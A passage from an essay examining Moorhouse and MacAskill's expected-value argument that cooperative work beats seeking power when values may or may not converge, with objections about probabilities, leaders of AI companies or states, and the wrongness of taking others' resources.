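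In the other situation, many humans, aliens and AIs would converge under good conditions. Humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and can then expect 10% of the potential value. Raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 gains 0.00001 × 0.1 of the potential value, which is also one part in a million. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a dedicated person could do better than this, so cooperative work in a world that can converge does more good than seeking power in a world that can't.

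They add a reason they call much more debatable. MacAskill suspects that if people don't converge, his own values after reflection would be fairly ordinary, and he wouldn't care so strongly about distant galaxies. The situation in which power-seeking looks attractive would then matter less to him.

The comparison leaves out how likely each situation is. If there is only a 5% chance that people can converge, the cooperative work has to achieve about 19 times as much when they can as the search for power achieves when they can't, just for the two to be equally worthwhile. It may well do so, but the conclusion is less secure than it looks from the two calculations.

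The argument also fails for the people who could do the most damage. Moorhouse and MacAskill partly concede this by making an exception for anyone who can enormously multiply their own power. Someone who runs a leading AI company or a powerful state might have a one in 1,000 chance of ruling the world. If nobody converges, that chance is worth a thousandth of the maximum by that person's standards, a thousand times more than an ordinary person could gain.

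A moral realist in that position should ask why their own view would be the right one. If they think almost everybody will miss the truth, they have probably missed it too. A subjectivist can't be wrong in quite the same way, but their values might still change after years of absolute power, or they might provoke rivals who reasoned the same way. An attempt to take over could also end in a war that leaves nothing for anyone.

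A simpler objection is that all these percentages measure only how good a future would be. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that someone can rank futures this way without believing that people must always bring about the best one. Most people think it is wrong to rob or enslave others even for a good cause. Ruth can believe that Owen is wasting his galaxy and also that she has no right to take it from him.
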